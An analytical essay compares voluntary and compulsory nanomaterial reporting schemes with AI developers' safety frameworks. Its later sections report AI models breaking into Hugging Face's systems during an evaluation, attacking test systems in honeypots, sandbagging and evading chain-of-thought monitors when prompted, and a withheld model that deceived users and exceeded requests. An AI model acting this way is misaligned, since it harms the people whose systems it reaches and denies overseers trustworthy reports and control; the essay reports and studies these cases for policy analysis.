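In the nanomaterials programme, companies reported 31% of the chemicals that the EPA considered commercially relevant, and many of those reports were about research samples. The contrast with the high-volume chemicals programme is greater than the percentages show, because sponsors in that programme promised a full set of basic data and ran new tests if existing studies were inadequate. But they had only promised the data, and some companies delivered it years late.

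The Challenge had both agreed tests and a threat, so it cannot show which made the difference. It also had advantages that officials could not have given the nanomaterials programme. The EPA could publish a list of the chemicals by name, so everyone could see which ones had no sponsor. The manufacturers were mostly large companies experienced in sharing the cost of tests.

The threat behind the Challenge was also more believable, although the EPA was relying on the same law. It is much easier to argue that large amounts of a substance are reaching people or the environment for a chemical made in hundreds of tonnes a year than for carbon nanotubes. To copy the Challenge for nanomaterials, the EPA would therefore have needed a legal power that it could use on small quantities of a material before it knew whether the material was dangerous. It could already require companies to report existing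 information, and a rule doing so was its most realistic backstop.

Hansen and Tickner did not expect voluntary programmes to produce enough safety information on their own. They recommended making voluntary nanomaterial programmes compulsory within three years. In the meantime, companies could work out how to produce the data, and regulators could learn from them while drafting the rules. On that timetable, reporting would have become compulsory for British companies by September 2009 and for American companies by January 2011.

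## Did compulsory reporting work better?

No government kept to the three-year timetable that Hansen and Tickner proposed. Europe's first compulsory register opened in France in January 2013, and more than 930 organisations reported to it that year, whereas Defra's voluntary scheme had received 13 submissions in two years. The American rule of 2017 did much worse than the French register and has drawn reports on fewer materials than the voluntary programme before it. Neither compulsory scheme has given regulators much evidence about which materials are dangerous.

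### California and Canada

In February 2009, a month after the EPA published its interim report, Denison's *Nano reporting goes mandatory* (2009) noted that France, California and Canada were all moving to mandatory reporting. California acted first. Its Department of Toxic Substances Control had just written to about 26 companies and universities that it believed made or imported carbon nanotubes, giving them a year to reply. State law required them to answer, but only with information they already had. Legal Planet's *Calling all nanotubes* (2009) concluded that the law probably did not allow the department to order safety tests.

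The department asked six questions, including who a company's main customers were and how it measured nanotubes in the workplace. Technology Law Source's *Stanford University Responds to California's DTSC Data Call-In for Carbon Nanotubes* (2010) analysed the first response received in January 2010, the month of the deadline. Some companies missed the deadline, and DTSC's web page, *Nanomaterials Information Call-In* (2010), had a section for them next to the replies. Defra and the EPA could not have published a list of defaulters because their schemes were voluntary.

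Canada took much longer. In January 2009 its government was preparing to question every organisation that had used more than a kilogram of nanomaterials in 2008, according to InterNano, a news service for nanomanufacturing. In a statement from the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, Maynard welcomed the plan as the world's first national reporting requirement. Years later, the Nanotechnology Industries Association noted that the scheme had "still not come to fruition".

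The Canadian government finally issued a compulsory notice in July 2015, the *Notice with respect to certain nanomaterials in Canadian commerce* (Canada Gazette, 2015). It applied to companies that had made or imported more than 100 kilograms of a listed nanomaterial in 2014, as the Food Packaging Forum reported. This threshold was a hundred times the one in the 2009 plan.

The notice covered the nanoscale forms of 206 substances, and companies reported that 53 were in commerce, according to the Government of Canada's *Nanomaterials*. Officials could also infer that, if companies had obeyed the law, none was making or importing more than 100 kilograms of any of the other 153. When nobody reported a material to Defra's voluntary scheme, officials could not tell whether nobody sold it or its makers had ignored the request.

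Canadian officials used the results to decide what to examine next. In 2021 they published an analysis of the health data missing for each of the 53 substances and began assessing nanoscale zinc oxide and titanium dioxide. They published their general framework for such assessments in March 2026, 17 years after the first reporting plan.

### The French register

French companies and research bodies must report every year on each nanoscale substance they make, import or distribute to professional users in quantities of 100 grams or more. They must state its identity, quantity and use. ANSES, the national agency for food, environmental and occupational safety, manages the register, R-Nano. According to *Article L523-4 du Code de l'environnement* (2023), published by the construction industry's safety body, OPPBTP, a company that fails to report risks a fine of €3,000, plus €300 for each further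 day. After 30 days, it could owe €12,000, a small sum for a large chemical manufacturer.

Participation was still high. According to the environment ministry's annual report, *Éléments issus des déclarations des substances à l’état nanoparticulaire* (2026), 1,092 French organisations submitted 9,051 declarations in 2025. They had made or imported about 340,000 tonnes of nanomaterials, which ANSES sorted into 188 chemical categories.

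The fine is probably not the only reason companies report. A supplier that declares a substance receives a number and must pass it on to its professional customers. A customer can enter that number in its own declaration, and the system fills in the substance's identity. In 2025, 92% of declarations used a supplier's number. A distributor therefore has its own reason to press a supplier for a declaration, much as the Swiss retailers pressed theirs. Even foreign suppliers, which French law does not oblige to report, have begun doing so to help their French customers. The number of companies from elsewhere in Europe that declared in their own name rose from 37 in 2014 to 86 in 2025.

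Trade secrets proved manageable. French rules automatically keep quantities, customers and most details of a substance's identity confidential. The chemical name and uses are normally public, and in 2025 companies asked to withhold some of that information in only 127 declarations.

The number of French organisations reporting has nevertheless fallen by about a quarter, from 1,490 in 2014. Fewer companies may be handling nanomaterials, or more may be ignoring the duty to report. The count alone does not show which, so even a compulsory register needs inspectors to look for companies that should have reported but didn't.

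### The American rule

According to EDF (2017), the EPA's 2017 rule followed years of opposition from industry and other parts of the federal government. Companies must report once on each distinct nanoscale form of an existing chemical, giving the EPA the material's identity, production volume, uses and likely exposures, along with any health and safety information they have. For a new form, they normally report 135 days before production starts. TSCA allows civil penalties of up to $37,500 a day for each violation, before adjustment for inflation, which is far more than the French penalties.

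Few reports arrived. In 2020 the EPA had forecast 285 a year. According to EPA's *Chemical-Specific Rules under the Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(a)*, a 2024 paperwork estimate, it received 27 in the three years to August 2023:

27 ÷ 3 = 9 a year

9 ÷ 285 = 3% of the forecast

Only 37 companies had reported since the rule began. The EPA said its old forecast used expected submissions and its new one used actual submissions, which does not explain the gap between them. By May 2025 the EPA had received a total of 90 notifications, mostly for metals and metal oxides (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *OECD Tour de Table Includes Information on TSCA Developments Regarding Nanomaterials*). The voluntary programme had collected information on 123 materials in less than a year.

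The exemptions probably explain much of this. Companies do not have to report materials they have notified to the EPA as new chemicals since 2005, or materials without unique or novel properties, and some small firms do not have to report at all. In addition, more than 60 of the 123 materials in the voluntary programme came from a single laboratory supplier. But some companies may not be complying, and the EPA's totals do not show how many.

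The EPA has learned more by reviewing new chemicals. It has received almost 300 notices for nanomaterials, including carbon nanotubes, since 2005. Companies have a strong reason to send these notices because they cannot lawfully start making a new chemical until the agency has reviewed it, whereas a company that already sells a nanoscale form of an existing chemical gains nothing by coming forward. The EPA still uses these reviews to impose conditions, such as restricting companies to the uses they described.

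### How far can the counts be compared?

| Scheme | Legal duty | Reports received |
|---|---|---|
| UK voluntary scheme, 2006–08 | None | 13 submissions |
| US voluntary programme, 2008 | None | 123 materials from 29 organisations |
| French register, 2025 | Every year, from 100 grams of a substance | 9,051 declarations from 1,092 French organisations |
| US rule, 2017 to May 2025 | Once for each material, with exemptions | 90 notifications |

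The French figures exaggerate the effect of compulsion. Most French declarants are distributors, so one batch of titanium dioxide can produce several declarations as it moves through the supply chain, and the same companies declare again the next year. The French definition also covers particles with at least one dimension between 1 and 100 nanometres, whereas Defra's required at least two dimensions but allowed up to 200 nanometres. The French register includes long-established materials such as carbon black and silica.

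British figures from the same period suggest how much this matters. The Environment Agency's survey of 2012 and 2013 found 66 organisations working with nanomaterials, while France had more than 930 declarants in 2013. The two economies are of similar size, so France is unlikely to have had fourteen times as many such organisations.

The difference is still large after a severe correction. If only one in ten of the French organisations would have fallen within Defra's scheme, that would be about 109, eight times the number of submissions Defra received. The American result suggests that legal force does not explain all of this difference. The EPA's scheme was also compulsory and carried heavier penalties, but it covered a much narrower group of materials and had no equivalent of the French numbers that customers ask their suppliers for.

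### What the declarations left out

In 2013, *1er recensement des nanoparticules*, an article in the French doctors' newspaper *Le Quotidien du Médecin*, reported that more than 40% of the 2,776 declarations that officials could analyse did not properly identify the substance. Its headline nevertheless predicted that officials would soon identify the health risks of nanoparticles.

A later review, ANSES's *Nanomaterials*, found that the problem had lasted. It examined 52,000 declarations from 2013 to 2017 and judged 90% of the data on characteristics such as size, surface area and surface charge unusable. Only 10% of the declarations gave correct information about uses. ANSES blamed the flexibility it had allowed companies at the start, when they could enter "information unavailable" instead of an answer.

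The supplier-number system helps explain the high participation, but it also spreads bad data. Suppose a manufacturer leaves the surface area blank and sells to ten distributors, each of which sells to ten more. If they all use the supplier's number, 111 declarations will have the same gap. Since 2022, French manufacturers and importers have had to fill in certain physical and chemical data and can no longer leave them out because a supplier did not provide them. ANSES considers the declarations better than they were, but its *Exploitation des données issues de la déclaration annuelle des substances* (2025) still found that they gave only patchy information about uses, worksites and workers' exposure.

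French law allows the authorities to request whatever toxicity and exposure data a company has, but by January 2026 they had never done so. Companies can hardly be blamed for not providing it. Under the American rule, companies must report existing health data but don't have to produce any. A company that has never tested its material can therefore comply fully with either law without doing any tests.

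Compulsory reporting did not settle what a nanomaterial is, either. In France, a powder counts if at least half of its particles, by number, are nanoscale. A powder with 51% therefore counts and one with 49% does not, although there is no reason to expect their toxicity to differ. ANSES wants a lower cut-off. The European Commission revised its recommended definition in 2022, but France still uses one modelled on the 2011 version. In 2025, ANSES was testing how the new definition would affect existing declarations. American companies had similar trouble. The first question in the EPA's guidance for them (2017) was how to tell "genuinely new" nanoscale materials from traditional products.

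A recent British survey shows that companies still leave gaps in what they report. Since 2021, suppliers of offshore oil and gas chemicals have had to identify any nanomaterial they deliberately add to a product before they can register it for offshore use. To close gaps in that identification, Cefas, the government's marine science agency, surveyed suppliers between June and August 2025, partly on behalf of the Dutch regulator. Cefas' *Nanomaterial Survey* (2026) reports that the agency received limited data and that many questions were not fully answered. Cefas gave the companies until 1 September 2026 to send the missing information or explain why they could not. Although identifying the nanomaterials was compulsory, answering the survey may well have been voluntary, as Cefas mentioned no penalty for ignoring it.

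### Who used the data?

A few French health and safety bodies have a legal right to see the confidential declarations. They made just over 28 requests for data between 2013 and 2025, roughly two a year. Some of the resulting work was useful, including studies of construction workers' exposure to titanium dioxide. ANSES itself noticed that companies were declaring nanomaterials for use in pesticides, which it might not have known to investigate without the register. It wrote to the main suppliers, traced nearly all of the declarations to secondary ingredients that might be nanoscale, and then commissioned an exploratory study.

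Much of the low use is due to the confidentiality rules, which made companies comfortable with reporting. ANSES complained in its earlier review that these strict rules limited what anyone could do with the data, and in 2025 it was still asking the government to give access to research organisations and workplace health services. It also wanted a searchable database for the public, which gets an annual report and downloadable tables.

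### Why the EU chose an observatory

In 2012, ten EU member states and Croatia asked the European Commission for a European reporting scheme. Meanwhile, several countries set up their own. Norway began asking about nanoscale substances in its existing product register in 2013. Denmark created a register for products sold to the public, with a first deadline of August 2015, and Belgium opened one in January 2016. A company that sold in all these countries had to follow different rules in each.

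The Commission decided against an EU-wide register and instead funded the European Union Observatory for Nanomaterials, a website that the European Chemicals Agency opened in 2017. The observatory gathers existing information from REACH, the national registers and published research, and cannot require companies to supply more. The Commission's main argument was that a register would be disproportionate, because it would cost companies money and show where nanomaterials were but not whether they were safe. Environmental and consumer groups replied that an observatory without legal powers could only repeat what companies had already disclosed.

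The Commission was right that REACH is a better tool for obtaining safety data. Since January 2020, companies that register a substance under REACH have had to supply specific information on its nanoscale forms, and regulators can require new tests. In Normandy, for example, the authorities formally ordered Toyo Ink, a pigment manufacturer, in August 2024 to revise its safety reports for the nanoscale forms of two substances. They gave the company four months, or eight if it needed new studies such as animal tests. According to DREAL Normandie's *Rapport de l'Inspection des installations classées* (2025), the company had complied by June 2025. The inspectors also asked it to check whether one of its nanoscale pigments was reaching the Seine.

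But REACH's one-tonne threshold is 10,000 times the French one, so, as ANSES points out, REACH misses the many uses that involve small amounts. Companies can also register as a group, which makes it harder to trace who handles what. ANSES considers the two systems complementary, which seems the better view, because a regulator needs toxicity data on the main materials and information on where the others are, and neither law provides both.

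*The Use of Metal and Non-metal Nanomaterials in Consumer Products* (2024), a study for the British product safety regulator, set out to establish which consumer goods on the British market contain nanomaterials, 18 years after Defra opened its scheme. With no official register to consult, the researchers relied on databases such as Denmark's Nanodatabase, which is separate from the official Danish register and accepts product submissions from anyone. In 2016 the people running it acknowledged that they did not know which nanomaterial almost half of the products contained. Even the French and Belgian registers would not have fully answered the question, because companies there register materials, not finished goods.

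### What toxicologists know now

The concern about carbon nanotubes has proved justified, at least for the long ones. European hazard assessors now place long multi-walled nanotubes in category 1B for cancer, meaning they presume that inhaling the tubes can cause cancer in people. This category usually rests on animal evidence. The classification does not cover all nanotubes, which fits the Edinburgh experiment's finding that length matters. In 2022 the assessors also classified silver, including nanosilver, as a suspected reproductive hazard, which is a weaker category.

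The safety of titanium dioxide is still disputed. In 2021 the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it could no longer consider the substance safe as a food additive, because it could not rule out damage to DNA, and the EU banned it from food the next year. The EU had also classified some titanium dioxide powders as suspected carcinogens when inhaled, but its General Court annulled that decision in 2022, and an appeal failed in 2025. The judges objected that experts interpreting a rat study had calculated how full the animals' lungs were from the density of single particles, although the particles form looser clumps that take up more room. The ruling therefore depended on how to measure a dose of titanium dioxide, which toxicologists were already arguing about in 1992.

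Agreed test methods now exist for some of the properties that mattered. The OECD adapted its standard inhalation tests to nanomaterials in 2018 and published a guideline for measuring particle size in 2022. Laboratories therefore have a common basis for the 90-day inhalation studies that were contentious in the 2000s. ANSES still reports that it is difficult to measure nanomaterials inside finished products and to design adequate toxicity studies.

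The classifications concern hazard, not exposure, and researchers do not appear to have traced any widespread disease to the nanomaterials that companies sold during the years of weak reporting. This is only partly reassuring, because the best attempt to look for such harm failed. In 2014 the French public health agency began following workers exposed to titanium dioxide, silica, carbon black and carbon nanotubes to see whether they developed lung or heart disease. Santé publique France's *Report on the EpiNano National Program* records that after ten years only 26 private employers had taken part, with 630 workers in total. The agency warned that the results could not represent the wider workforce and ended the programme.

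It cited the lack of incentives or legal powers among the reasons. More than a thousand French organisations declared their nanomaterials every year because the law required it, but no law required them to let researchers follow their workers. Even a larger study might have found nothing yet, because mesothelioma develops so slowly that any cases caused by exposure to long nanotubes in the late 2000s may not have appeared.

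## What do AI safety frameworks rest on, and who takes part?

Defra and the EPA wanted information from companies. An AI developer that publishes a safety framework makes a more demanding promise, because it may have to hold back its own product. But the developer also chooses the tests, decides what level of ability is too high, and judges whether its protections are good enough. The value of the promise depends on those tests and on whether the company accepts a result it dislikes. OpenAI produced a good deal of evidence on both in 2026, when one of its models became the first to reach Critical, the highest level in its framework.

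### How OpenAI applied its framework to Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. The company promises not to release a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. This extra requirement makes sense because a model that can break into computer systems could do so from inside the company's laboratory.

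OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the definition for computer security. A model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws, of every level of severity, in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish when someone gives it only a broad goal.

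OpenAI tested Astra, then still in development, on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model has to turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. A more capable model could not have scored higher, and OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen some of the material in training, so the company built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two flaws outside the test, which OpenAI had to report to the software's maintainers.

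Human experts then directed Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that escaped the sandbox, the sealed-off area meant to contain hostile web pages, and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user's account to full control. OpenAI concluded from all of this evidence that Astra was Critical, but did not name a score at which a model reaches that level.

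The company started acting before it reached that conclusion. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities and would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI confirmed the designation on 1 September.

In between, OpenAI held back a large amount of training, only partly because of the framework. During an earlier security test, other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. After that breach, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It kept a large training run for future versions of Astra on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the breach and the early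 evidence about Astra as grounds for concern, so outsiders can't tell how much training the company would have paused because of the framework alone.

The promised safeguards had to cover two dangers: criminals could use Astra to attack someone, or Astra could take harmful actions that nobody had authorised. Against criminals, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more reliably. It measured this with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into ignoring its rules. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the forbidden requests in these tests, and Astra refused 91.5%. Out of 1,000 such requests, the number that each model would fail to refuse is:

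1,000 × (100% − 59%) = 410 for GPT-5.6 Sol

1,000 × (100% − 91.5%) = 85 for Astra

The 85 would still have to get past automatic filters, and OpenAI also looks for abuse afterwards. It initially limited Astra's most advanced security abilities to a small group of testers. To guard against unauthorised actions, it added monitoring that can stop the model mid-task.

OpenAI judged that these measures reduced the risk enough, and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it said it could not rule out Critical capabilities. That judgment may well have been right, but "sufficiently minimized" has no numerical threshold, so an outsider cannot tell whether 85 in 1,000 passes or fails. Everyone who applies the standard belongs to the company or its board. An internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a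 committee of the board oversees the decision.

### Who has published a framework

Companies began to publish these policies in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them agreed to publish one by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later. In its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counts 12 companies with a published policy. METR's index of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, accounts for the other eight.

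| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| Signed but published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

12 ÷ 20 = 60%

This is a much better turnout than either nanomaterial programme had, and it includes the American companies with the most capable models. But all 20 companies had promised to publish a framework, which is the easiest of the Seoul commitments to check, and eight had not done so when METR compiled its index. The index is undated, so some of the eight may have published since.

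Three of the six companies without any framework (01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI) are Chinese, and another, Mistral, is the best-known French developer. The 60% excludes developers that never signed. The share among all companies able to build an advanced model would be lower, but it would depend on how "advanced" is defined.

The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by independent experts, reports that the number of companies with safety frameworks more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) describes most risk management by AI developers as still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of it a legal requirement.

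The latest activity is harder to interpret because those laws were approaching. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines drew near. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices fit the new legal requirements, and kept basing its own decisions on the Preparedness Framework. The companies that wrote frameworks in 2023 and 2024 faced no such deadlines, but some of the 2026 additions may be preparation for a legal duty.

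### Do companies keep to what they wrote?

It is harder to count how many developers follow their frameworks than how many publish them. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, summarising the international experts' finding in *Second key update* (2025), says implementation "can be mixed". CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of the 2026 report, notes that developers often keep control of key information about their systems, which makes compliance hard for outsiders to check.

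The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that wants stricter control of AI, compares companies' safety practices in its index. In summer 2026 it concluded that the frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules on who decides. The institute has campaigned on this subject for years, so its wording deserves some caution, but the case of Astra supports part of the criticism. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems but gives no number. OpenAI does state who makes the decision, but keeping that decision inside the company is a weakness.

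Companies also revise their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, and five of the nine date from 2026. A company ought to revise its rules when it learns something new about its models, and a policy left unchanged since 2023 would be more worrying than these revisions. But a company that can rewrite its own commitments can also weaken them and still comply fully.

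The institute believes that Anthropic weakened its policy, and recommended that the company reverse a step back in version 3.0, published in February 2026. This is one assessor's view, though not a hostile one, since the institute also credits Anthropic in the same index with a comparatively detailed framework, a commitment to outside audits and solid tests for some of the most serious dangers. Anyone measuring compliance therefore has to compare a company's conduct with both the version of its policy in force when it made the promise and the current one.

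Anthropic has made this easier in one respect by publishing dated safety goals and keeping an archive of old ones. The company pays outsiders who find jailbreaks that get around its filters against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal, dated 19 February 2026, to build its own method that would find at least as much as all of those outsiders together by 1 January 2027. The company said it had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding. It built an automated system, compared the results with the bounty programmes it had run between April and September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October, nearly three months early.

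Anthropic judged for itself whether it had kept this promise, and whether one set of jailbreaks is "more substantial" than another is partly a matter of opinion. Even so, this is a better kind of promise than one to keep risks low, because Anthropic set a deadline and a standard in advance, and any reader could have seen if it had missed the deadline.

OpenAI is revising its framework too. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company had started to rewrite the document, most of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI has a practical reason to do this, since the framework has no level above Critical and its writers had to imagine what a Critical model would be like. But it is also reconsidering its strictest rules just as they begin to constrain it. The company presented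 the changes it announced that month as a tightening of its standards, and the extra monitoring and paused training fit that description, but the new text will be better evidence of whether the standards have tightened.

### What a test can rule out

A framework works only if the tests reveal what a model can do. Tests are much better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. Astra showed that it could break out of a hardened browser by doing so. If it had failed, it might have lacked the ability, but the testers might also have given it poor instructions or too little time, or it might have been holding back.

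Researchers call the last of these sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, reported that the model could deliberately underperform on tests without its monitors noticing. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so this is evidence that it can sandbag undetected, but not that it does so unprompted. Still, when a model scores below a threshold, testers now also have to rule out sandbagging. This matters for models that companies have declared safe enough to need no special protection. It does not weaken the finding that Astra is Critical, because a model cannot fake a working attack on a browser.

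OpenAI's rule of acting when it "cannot rule out" a Critical capability is sensible because it puts the burden of proof on anyone claiming that a model lacks the capability. It is also more expensive, because testers will be able to rule out less as models improve, and a company that applies the rule consistently will have to add safeguards to more of its models.

Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in them, so a test before release could miss a dangerous ability. This is a bigger problem for tests of a model's conduct than for tests of its skill. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built honeypots, tasks with a planted opportunity to cheat. It gave each model some very hard security problems and watched whether the model would attack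 the surrounding systems instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

This is a large improvement, but a clean record proves less than it seems to. OpenAI did not give the number of tests in *Path to Astra*. If there were 100, and the model would in fact cheat 1% of the time, the chance that it would pass them all is:

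0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

A 1% rate would matter in a model that handles millions of tasks. More tests would narrow the range, but only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in actual use. Specialists disagree on how far it does. Experts consulted for *Loss of oversight*, a report by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), were divided on the value of honeypot evidence.

The tests can be dangerous. Testers may have to remove some of a model's protections to see everything it can do. The Hugging Face breach took place during a security evaluation, and OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. According to Axios, Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had also broken into real systems during evaluations.

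Even with a perfect test, a company would not know where to put the threshold. A threshold describes an ability, but the harm depends on who gets access to the model, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves. There is no accepted method for connecting the two. In aviation and nuclear power, operators write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough to run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any major frontier training run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in the older industries, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is difficult to predict.

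### Reading a model's reasoning

If a company cannot be sure from tests how a model will behave, it can monitor the model at work. The main method uses an automatic monitor to check the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer or act, for signs of planned misbehaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a machine-learning conference paper, found that this catches more misbehaviour than monitoring actions alone, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. It also found that the most capable models were generally, but not perfectly, open to monitoring, and warned that changes in training could make them less so.

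OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating there. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. The company found no sign that Astra hides coded messages in innocent-looking text, and thinks this may limit evasion to tasks that need little reasoning. But OpenAI relied on monitoring as one of its safeguards when it released Astra, and monitoring had become less reliable for the model that most needed it.

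This also complicates some of the good news about Astra's behaviour. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. It may have misbehaved half as often. If the monitor relied partly on written reasoning, however, Astra may also have given less away. With invented figures, both explanations produce the same result:

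| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra, if it misbehaves less | Astra, if it reveals less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with serious misbehaviour | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Share that the monitor catches | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Flags | 80 | 40 | 40 |

Astra also did better in the honeypots and in a test of what it did after an automatic reviewer had refused it permission. In both, OpenAI looked at the model's actions rather than its writing. Some of the improvement is therefore probably real, though the number of flags alone cannot show how much.

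*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar trend at Anthropic, where Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team, which studies what goes on inside models, had long aimed for a full account of how these networks work. In December 2026 it said it was now putting more effort into tools that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Some of these tools translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text, so that a monitor can look for thoughts the model never wrote down. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

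Government specialists take much the same view. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published the day before Lindsey's post, describes many monitoring techniques as new and their "efficacy and limits" as poorly understood by researchers. UK AISI's earlier *Loss of oversight*, which drew on interviews with many researchers, concluded that much of current AI oversight rests on foundations that are likely to erode unless someone acts to preserve them. Many of the experts interviewed were more hopeful about training models to be easier to oversee, and thought that with enough effort this could become a central part of oversight. That work is at an early stage, and it is unclear whether a model trained to be open will stay open in use.

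### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence that a company can't interpret its own standards however it likes. The company had planned to launch the model in October. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), people expected it to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at tasks done without human help.

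The model did badly in internal tests. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model showed what the company regarded as a high level of deception and would go beyond what a user had asked for without checking back. These faults of conduct, rather than ability, would matter most in the work customers were expected to want the model for, because a person who leaves an agent alone for hours has to trust its account of what it did.

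OpenAI had already trained the model, and withdrawing it meant giving up sales and attention in a market where rivals release new models every few weeks. The company also had to admit in public that the model had failed, less than a month after calling GPT-6 Astra its best-aligned model so far. A company that treated its standards as publicity could have described the deception as a known limitation and released the model anyway. In November, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

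This case alone supports only limited conclusions. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so OpenAI still had a leading product to offer, and it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The delay may have set it back by weeks rather than by a whole generation of products. A deceptive model could also have driven away customers, especially so soon after the Hugging Face breach, so caution may have served OpenAI's commercial interests.

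It is also uncertain whether the framework produced the decision. Its levels concern what a model can do, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra failed on how it behaved. OpenAI had connected the two in *Path to Astra*, which said that a model with Critical abilities needs a very high standard of alignment, meaning that it reliably does what people intend. The company may have been applying that rule, or its managers may just have disliked what they saw.

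The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision, and OpenAI confirmed it later that day. A company has much less reason to publicise a case in which its managers released a model despite staff doubts.

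## Does the nanomaterial record count against voluntary AI frameworks?

People who want a precedent for AI safety rules usually look to older, more heavily regulated industries. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that researchers often draw on nuclear power, civil aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance. A smaller group, many of them at Arizona State University, has looked at nanotechnology. They focus mainly on soft law, meaning codes, standards and voluntary programmes that set expectations a government cannot directly enforce. They mostly conclude that soft law had mixed results for nanotechnology and that AI needs a better-designed version.

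### What writers on AI have taken from nanotechnology

*Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Historical Uses of Soft Law Governance* (Gutierrez, Marchant and Tournas, 2020) compared nanotechnology, environmental technology, information technology and the life sciences. It concluded a special issue of the law journal *Jurimetrics* that included a case study of each field. In a 2021 Carnegie Council podcast, Gutierrez explained that companies followed the successful programmes because they expected a law if they didn't, hoped to prevent one, or benefited from taking part in some other way. American video game publishers, for example, created their own rating system to avoid labels imposed by Congress.

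The nanomaterial schemes fit this account, since companies that ignored them faced little threat and missed little reward. But case histories cannot prove that incentives made the difference, because the researchers already knew which programmes had succeeded.

The Arizona researchers also collected 634 soft law programmes on AI published by the end of 2019. Only 31% disclosed any means of implementing or enforcing the programme. This is weak evidence about today's safety frameworks, because the first of them appeared almost four years later. The collection also includes few programmes that closely resemble the nanomaterial schemes. According to *Soft law 2.0*, the project's summary on an OECD website, 79% of the programmes were principles, recommendations or strategies, and only 16 of the 634 were certification schemes or voluntary programmes.

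The team calls its remedy "Soft Law 2.0", a name Marchant and Gutierrez (2023) used as the title of a law journal article. The summary recommends building incentives and ways of showing compliance into every programme from the start. For example, insurers could refuse to cover companies that ignore a code, or funders could refuse them grants.

Diana Bowman wrote the special issue's case study of nanotechnology, according to ASU Law. Tournas and Bowman (2021), in *AI Insurance*, draw on it to argue that the voluntary measures varied in their success, but that their great merit was that governments and companies designed them while the science was still uncertain and ran them while products were coming to market. This is a low standard, because a scheme can be early and still achieve very little, as Defra's did when it received 13 submissions.

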